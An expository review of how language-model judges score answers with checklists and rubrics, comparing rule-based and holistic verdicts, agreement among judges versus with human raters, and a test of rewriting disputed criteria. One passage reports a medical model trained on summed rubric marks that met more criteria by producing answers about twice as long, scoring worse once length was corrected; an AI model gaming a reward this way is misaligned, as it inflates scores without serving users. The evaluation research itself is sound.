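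Each checklist has objective and subjective criteria. Many of T-Tech's requests come from templates in which only some of the text changes. A criterion is objective if it comes from the fixed wording and subjective if it comes from the parts that vary. For example, if a template asks for a two-sentence summary of a customer call, the length limit is objective. A criterion about the refund discussed in one particular call would be subjective, even if it is just as easy to check.

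### Four designs

- No criteria: the judge compares the two answers directly.
- Criteria as guidance: the judge reads the checklist and gives one verdict, without marking each criterion.
- Marks merged by a rule: the judge marks every criterion pass or fail for both answers in a single call, and a fixed rule picks the winner.
- Marks and an overall verdict: the judge marks every criterion, then gives its own verdict in the same call.

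Under the rule, an answer that fails any objective criterion loses outright. The subjective criteria decide only if both answers pass every objective criterion. Tsymboi and colleagues don't specify how to combine the subjective marks, or what happens when both answers fail an objective criterion.

Suppose a template asks for a reply to a customer in at most 80 words, and this customer is complaining about a bank card that is late for the third time. Here are invented marks for two replies:

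| Criterion | Type | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 80 words | Objective | Fail (84 words) | Pass |
| Greets the customer by name | Objective | Pass | Pass |
| Promises no compensation | Objective | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the new delivery date | Subjective | Pass | Fail |
| Apologises for the earlier delays | Subjective | Pass | Fail |
| Explains how to pay by phone until the card arrives | Subjective | Pass | Pass |

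The rule eliminates A for its four extra words, and B wins. A plain sum would favour A by five passes to four. A judge giving an overall verdict could also choose A, because the customer needs the date more than the company needs a slightly shorter email. But if the reply has to fit into a text message, 80 words may be a real limit, and the rule would be right to eliminate A.

### Results

The judge was DeepSeek-V3-0324. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. Each kappa is the mean of three runs.

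| Design | Summarization | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Criteria as guidance | **0.68** | 0.55 |
| Marks merged by a rule | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Marks and an overall verdict | 0.58 | **0.79** |

Using the best design for each task raises the average for open-ended requests from 0.57 to 0.72.

Showing the judge the checklist raised kappa on both tasks, by 0.07 and 0.06. Having the judge also mark every criterion raised kappa well above the level with the checklist alone on content generation, even when the rule chose the winner. But on summaries, both designs that used marks did worse than using no criteria.

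The overall verdict was better than the rule by 0.05 on summaries and 0.09 on content generation. If T-Tech had to use one design for both tasks, marks with an overall verdict would average about 0.65 and guidance alone about 0.64, so either design's advantage comes mostly from matching it to the task.

### The same rule with people's marks

The rule works much better when people do the marking. Each annotator marked the criteria and gave an overall verdict. Tsymboi and colleagues applied the rule to each annotator's marks, and the majority result matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.85 on summaries and 0.87 on content generation. With the objective criteria alone, kappa was 0.72 and 0.49. The criteria therefore cover most of what decided people's verdicts, and the subjective ones matter more for content generation than for summaries.

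The judge's marks, merged by the same rule, gave only 0.53 and 0.70. One likely reason is that the rule magnifies mistakes on objective criteria. Suppose both answers meet five objective criteria, and the judge wrongly fails each answer on each criterion 5% of the time. It will then eliminate each answer 23% of the time, and in 35% of pairs it will eliminate one answer but not the other. A single false mark is enough to decide those pairs, regardless of the subjective criteria. This would do more harm on summaries, where the objective criteria account for more of people's verdicts.

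Qian and colleagues found a similar weakness in rubrics arranged as trees. They edited answers to violate known criteria and counted a judge as right only if it identified exactly those violations. Even when it checked every criterion, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on only 23.9% of answers with violations in several parts of the rubric. When it first checked the broad headings and skipped those that seemed fine, this fell to 16.4%, because wrongly passing a heading meant missing every violation under it.

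Some of the gap between people's marks and the judge's also arises because people's marks and verdicts come from the same person, who is likely to be consistent. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, measured this effect on data in which four people rated each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Their rule picks an answer only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when applied to that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when applied to the average ratings of the other three people. A human marker might therefore also fall well short of 0.85 when predicting other people's verdicts, although T-Tech's majority labels should reduce the difference.

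### What an overall verdict can recover

Unlike a rule, which can use only the marks it receives, a judge that still has both texts can also consider qualities that no criterion mentions, such as whether a reply sounds like a form letter.

A checklist can also miss excessive length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares two rewards for training a model on medical questions. One adds up separate marks, and the other is a single score from a judge that reads the whole rubric. After 200 training steps, the model trained on summed marks met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% for the other, but its answers were about twice as long. On HealthBench Professional, it scored higher before a correction for length (68.3 against 64.1) and lower after it (44.6 against 53.5). This may be because the judge stopped raising its overall score once further points no longer improved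 the answer, while the sum kept rising with each one.

An overall verdict can also reflect how much each criterion matters. With equal weights, minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, while under T-Tech's rule an excellent reply could be rejected over a trivial fault. Pass/fail marks also hide the size of a fault, since 84 words and 300 words both fail an 80-word limit. The judge can consider how serious each failure is and disregard marks that seem wrong.

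The T-Tech results fit these explanations but can't distinguish between them. They also don't show that an overall verdict is better than code in general, because they cover only one strict coded rule. A weighted sum of the same marks might have done better.

Code can also handle priorities if someone states them in advance. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each rubric into a small program before the model saw any answers. A program can cap the total score if an answer fails a safety check, for example. On four test sets, the programs exactly matched the reference score 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points more often than a flat weighted sum of the same marks did. Part of the gain may come from how the programs rounded the final score, and the flat sum sometimes had the higher correlation. The researchers didn't compare the programs with an overall verdict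 given after the marks.

### When the judge supplies the priorities

A judge that gives an overall verdict after marking the criteria can correct for a rigid rule, but it can also apply priorities that nobody chose. On *RubricBench*, judges sometimes marked every criterion and then chose an answer that failed an essential one.

Pan and colleagues tested this with pairs in which each answer did better on at least one criterion and the instructions didn't rank the criteria, so the criteria didn't determine a winner. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of these it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. When the prompt told it to withhold a verdict in such cases, it did so in all 400 trials.

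Such conflicts may be a minority of real comparisons. In another data set that Pan and colleagues used, people rated 30,425 pairs of answers on four criteria. In 78% of the pairs, one answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, so any positive weights would give the same winner. Picking that answer contradicted the rater's overall verdict only 0.9% of the time. When one answer was ahead on three criteria and behind on the fourth, picking it contradicted the verdict 3.9% of the time. Priorities matter mostly in pairs of this second kind, and developers whose application has firm priorities should state them instead of leaving them to the judge.

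### How far the validation can be trusted

Without the number of pairs or confidence intervals, readers can't tell how precise the kappas are. For a rough estimate, suppose each task had 100 pairs, chance agreement was 40%, and two designs' successes on the same pairs had a correlation of 0.5. The gain of 0.07 on summaries would then be about one standard error, and it would take about 400 pairs to make it two. With 100 pairs, the gain of 0.30 on content generation would be more than four standard errors, and the overall verdict's lead of 0.09 over the rule would be about one and a half. Averaging three runs reduces the judge's randomness, but not the uncertainty from having few pairs. Requests from the same template may also produce similar errors, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

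Tsymboi and colleagues chose the best design for each task from the same results they report as its validation, and they mention no separate test set. This makes the figures for the chosen designs somewhat too high. With 100 pairs, the best of four equally good designs would typically score about 0.05 above their average, which is most of the gain on summaries. This effect can't explain the much larger gain on content generation.

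The description suggests that the human verdicts used to validate the judge came from the same exercise in which people marked the criteria. If so, the checklist may have drawn people's attention to the same points the judge considered. The judge without criteria would then be at a disadvantage for a reason that wouldn't apply to ordinary users. The study also didn't test a judge that writes an equally long analysis without a checklist, so some of the gain on content generation could come from the extra reasoning.

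The study tested all four designs with only one judge, DeepSeek-V3-0324. DeepSeek (2025) released it in March 2025, 18 months before the study appeared, and recommended it for tasks that don't need complex reasoning. A newer judge might mark criteria more accurately, which would help the rule most, or it might need the checklist less. But better reasoning won't necessarily make a judge's marks match people's. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 23 pairs on which four people all saw the same conflict between criteria, and told it to withhold a verdict if it found a conflict. It still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, each time because its own marks showed no conflict.

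Tsymboi and colleagues also used three other judges to rescore the models they were comparing. T-Tech's new model came first with all four judges, but its lead over the much larger Qwen3-235B was 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V3-0324 and only 0.3 to 0.6 points with the others. They didn't compare the other three judges' verdicts with the annotators', so it is unclear which lead is closest to what people would have found.

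## Clearer criteria and agreement among judges versus agreement with people

Splitting a judgement into criteria often makes judges more consistent. With Branch-Solve-Merge, swapping the order of the answers changed fewer verdicts, and in *Prosa* three judges ranked 16 models almost identically once they scored answers against yes/no criteria. But more consistent verdicts may not agree any better with people's judgements.

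### Two sources of consistency

A judge's score can be modeled as the sum of three parts: the quality people have in mind, a preference that all the judges share but people don't, and the judge's own random error. Judges agree more when their random errors shrink, which brings them closer to people, but also when the shared preference grows, which takes them further away. Higher agreement among judges therefore can't show which of these happened.

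Members of a group can also agree with one another while the group disagrees with another group. The expert and crowdworker panels that Narayanan compared had rated the 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval collection. Each panel was fairly consistent, but the two panels' average ratings correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07. The experts' consistency also came partly from the rating procedure. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's earlier scores.

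Shared criteria can have a similar effect on language models. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts by two models. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the average correlation between judges was 0.22 for one model's texts and 0.25 for the other's. When the judges had to organise their criteria under the same five headings, such as style and structure, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. The researchers had no human ratings, so they couldn't tell which scores were more accurate. In another test, Claude and Gemini gave 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, although China had banned such businesses in 2021.

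### A clear criterion with the wrong meaning

In an invented example, five judges check four summaries of an article about a council's decision to close a library. The criterion is "The summary includes the important details." People take this to mean the decision and its effects on residents. Two judges read it the same way, but the other three look for names and figures. An editor notices the disagreement and rewrites the criterion to match the majority's reading, as "The summary includes the main names and figures."

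| Summary | Decision and effects | Names and figures | People's verdict | Judges passing it, before | Judges passing it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Pass | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Pass | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Fail | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | No | No | Fail | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Before the editor chooses one reading of the criterion, two judges picked at random agree 70% of the time, and a judge agrees with people 70% of the time. Afterwards, the judges always agree with one another but agree with people only 50% of the time. If the editor had chosen the other reading, both figures would have been 100%. The editor can tell from the judges' verdicts that the original criterion is ambiguous, but not which reading is right.

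### A test of rewriting disputed criteria

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested this kind of repair in October 2026. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 also did the editing. It split the SummEval and USR rubrics into sub-criteria and left HealthBench's 34 categories of criteria unchanged, which made 75 in all.

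The judges then marked each sub-criterion on a fifth of the data, set aside for development. Han and Kim ranked the sub-criteria by how often pairs of judges disagreed. They selected the most disputed ones from each rubric, up to five and never more than half. The editor saw the cases the judges had disagreed on, with their reasons, and rewrote each selected sub-criterion once. Where possible, the new version included examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. Neither the selection nor the rewriting used human labels.

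The remaining data came from three sources:

- **SummEval:** 320 of the news summaries, rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The human score is the average of three experts.
- **HealthBench meta-evaluation:** 799 cases in which physicians had decided whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. The human label is the majority verdict.
- **USR Topical-Chat:** 288 replies from conversations about set topics, rated on six qualities such as naturalness and use of the supplied facts. The human score is the average of three annotators.

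Every judge scored all of this under six versions of the rubric:

- **Original:** the data set's own guidelines for human raters.
- **Published method:** G-Eval's prompts for SummEval, a similar prompt for USR and the official grading prompt for HealthBench.
- **General rewrite:** the editor rewrites the original once, without information about where the judges disagree.
- **List:** the original presented as a list of sub-criteria.
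- **Disputed criteria rewritten:** the list with 23 selected sub-criteria rewritten.
- **Control:** the list with 23 others, drawn at random from those not selected, rewritten in the same way.

The control is there because almost any edit that adds examples might help. In the control, 16 of the 23 rewritten sub-criteria had examples, compared with 12 of the 23 disputed ones.

Including some repeated runs, the experiment took 129,770 requests to the judges and cost about $237. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the main runs, but recorded them in their own version-controlled files rather than in a public registry.

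### More agreement among judges, but not with experts

In this table, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. Agreement with people is between the judges' combined score and the human score, measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's correlation for USR and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.

| Rubric | SummEval: judges | SummEval: people | HealthBench: judges | HealthBench: people | USR: judges | USR: people |
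|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Published method | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| General rewrite | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| List | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Control | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |

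Just listing the sub-criteria did not make the judges more consistent, and on SummEval it lowered their agreement by 0.021 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.038). The judges still gave one overall score for each quality, so this result doesn't show whether scoring the sub-criteria separately would make them more consistent.

Han and Kim planned these nine comparisons as their main tests. Each figure is the change from rewriting the disputed criteria, with its 95% interval.

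| Data set | Among judges, compared with original | Among judges, compared with control | With people, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

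On SummEval, the judges clearly agreed more with one another, and the control shows that this increase depended on which criteria the editor rewrote. Their agreement with the experts did not measurably change.

However, the rewritten criteria didn't make every judge more consistent. When Han and Kim repeated the same requests, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini changed their SummEval scores less often with the rewritten criteria, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 changed theirs more often. Three of the five judges come from the same family as the editor, so the editor may also have favoured wording that those three interpret similarly.

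On the other two data sets, no result met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. They would count a gain in agreement among judges only if it was at least 0.05, and both intervals for the comparison with the original end below 0.05. The HealthBench interval for agreement with people lies entirely below zero, but the loss is not significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

HealthBench was a weak test because the five rewritten categories covered only 15% of the cases. If agreement on those cases had risen by 0.1, overall agreement would have risen by only about 0.015, and the comparison with the control can't rule out a rise that small.

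### What the SummEval interval rules out

The interval for the change in agreement with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or a somewhat larger loss is possible, but a gain of much more than 0.02 is unlikely. Han and Kim did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, and they warn against reading the result as proof of no change.

Even if the rewriting only reduced random error, the expected gain may be small, because averaging five judges already removes most of that error. If one judge's reliability is a, the reliability of the average is 5a/(1 + 4a). Using alpha as a rough measure of a, the rewriting raised the reliability of the average from 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation with people should grow with the square root of reliability, so tau would rise from 0.501 to only about 0.509, which is well inside the interval. The main comparison therefore can't distinguish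 a modest improvement from a change that pulled the judges towards their own interpretation of the criteria.

On SummEval, agreement with experts was 0.022 lower when the editor rewrote the disputed criteria than when it rewrote the control ones, with an interval for the difference from −0.043 to just above zero. Less random error should have made it about 0.01 higher. Agreement was also lower than with the control on HealthBench (by 0.007) and USR (by 0.012), although both intervals include zero. These results fit the library example, but the comparison was secondary and not corrected for multiple tests.

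Disagreement among judges also can't reveal a criterion that they all misread. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply asks the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that a reply made only of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong mark without an explanation. If every judge on the panel had made this mistake, the criterion would have looked clear.

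### Checkable and subjective criteria

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, from Microsoft Research, compares three kinds of agreement on the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored every answer on three rubrics. The task quality rubric covers whether the answer does what the question requires, which can usually be checked. The linguistic acceptability rubric covers whether the language is grammatical and natural, and the hallucination rubric covers whether the answer contains unsupported content. The researchers class the last two as subjective.

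The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the correlation expected between a judge and a person if both rated the same quality and differed only through random error. It is the square root of (person–person × judge–judge).

| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Share of the human level | Expected from random error alone |
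|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.50 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.36 |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agree with one another about as much as people do, but they agree much less with people. Random error can't explain this gap, so the judges must share a standard that differs from the human one. The gap also appears on task quality, but it is smaller.

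Every correlation here compares one rater with another. Comparing the judges with the average of all three people instead raises their correlation for task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, which would wrongly make them look better than human raters.

Adding judges helps only up to a point, because averaging cancels random errors but not preferences the judges share. On linguistic acceptability, one judge's correlation with the average of two people is about 0.25, converted from the angles the researchers report. The average of all five judges reaches 0.38, and the researchers project about 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges, which is still below the 0.43 a third person reaches. On task quality, the average of two judges does slightly better than a third person.

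The kind of criterion matters because facts settle what a checkable criterion means, while each rater has to decide what counts under a subjective one. For a question about which documents a person needs to open a bank account, there is a standard list, and all five judges and all three people gave full marks. In another of the researchers' examples, the user wants to complain about a local health centre whose staff demand money. The judges favour detailed instructions for filing a complaint, but people also want the answer to recognise that the user depends on the centre and may fear retaliation. Defining "helpful" more precisely could commit the judges to either view.

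The researchers chose these examples by hand, and task quality is the only checkable rubric among them, so some other feature of that rubric might explain part of the difference. Judges may also be worse at assessing grammar in some of these languages. The gap between agreement among judges and agreement between judges and people was 0.227 for Bengali and almost zero for Telugu.

### Adding information about what people mean

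Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to a checklist for statistical studies. One item asked whether a paper included information about the distribution of its variables. Models often accepted basic descriptive statistics, while experts wanted evidence that the authors had examined the distribution itself. The revised item therefore gave examples of suitable tests.

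After the revision, which also drew on feedback from eight experts, all five models agreed more with the human labels on 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. GPT-5 mini's kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73. Some of the gain came from removing four items, including one on which the models had matched the human label only about 10% of the time. The researchers also adapted the old human labels to the new items instead of collecting new labels.

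Examples can carry the same information if people have scored them. In Han and Kim's experiment, the examples carried only the judges' own verdicts. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) added context and three essays with human scores to rubrics for marking essays. On one writing task, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human markers by 0.05 to 0.11 (Kendall's tau) on each of five qualities. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, however, the same additions lowered agreement on four of the five qualities, significantly on three of them, and did not change it on the fifth.

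Dropping disputed criteria avoids having to choose a meaning for them. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept only criteria on which the judges usually agreed, and kappa with human labels on a set of legal tasks rose from 0.604 to 0.743. But the second figure covers fewer criteria, and the judges' agreement with each other on a criterion was only weakly correlated (0.127) with their agreement with people about it. Filtering this way may also discard the criteria that matter most to people, if those are hard to judge.
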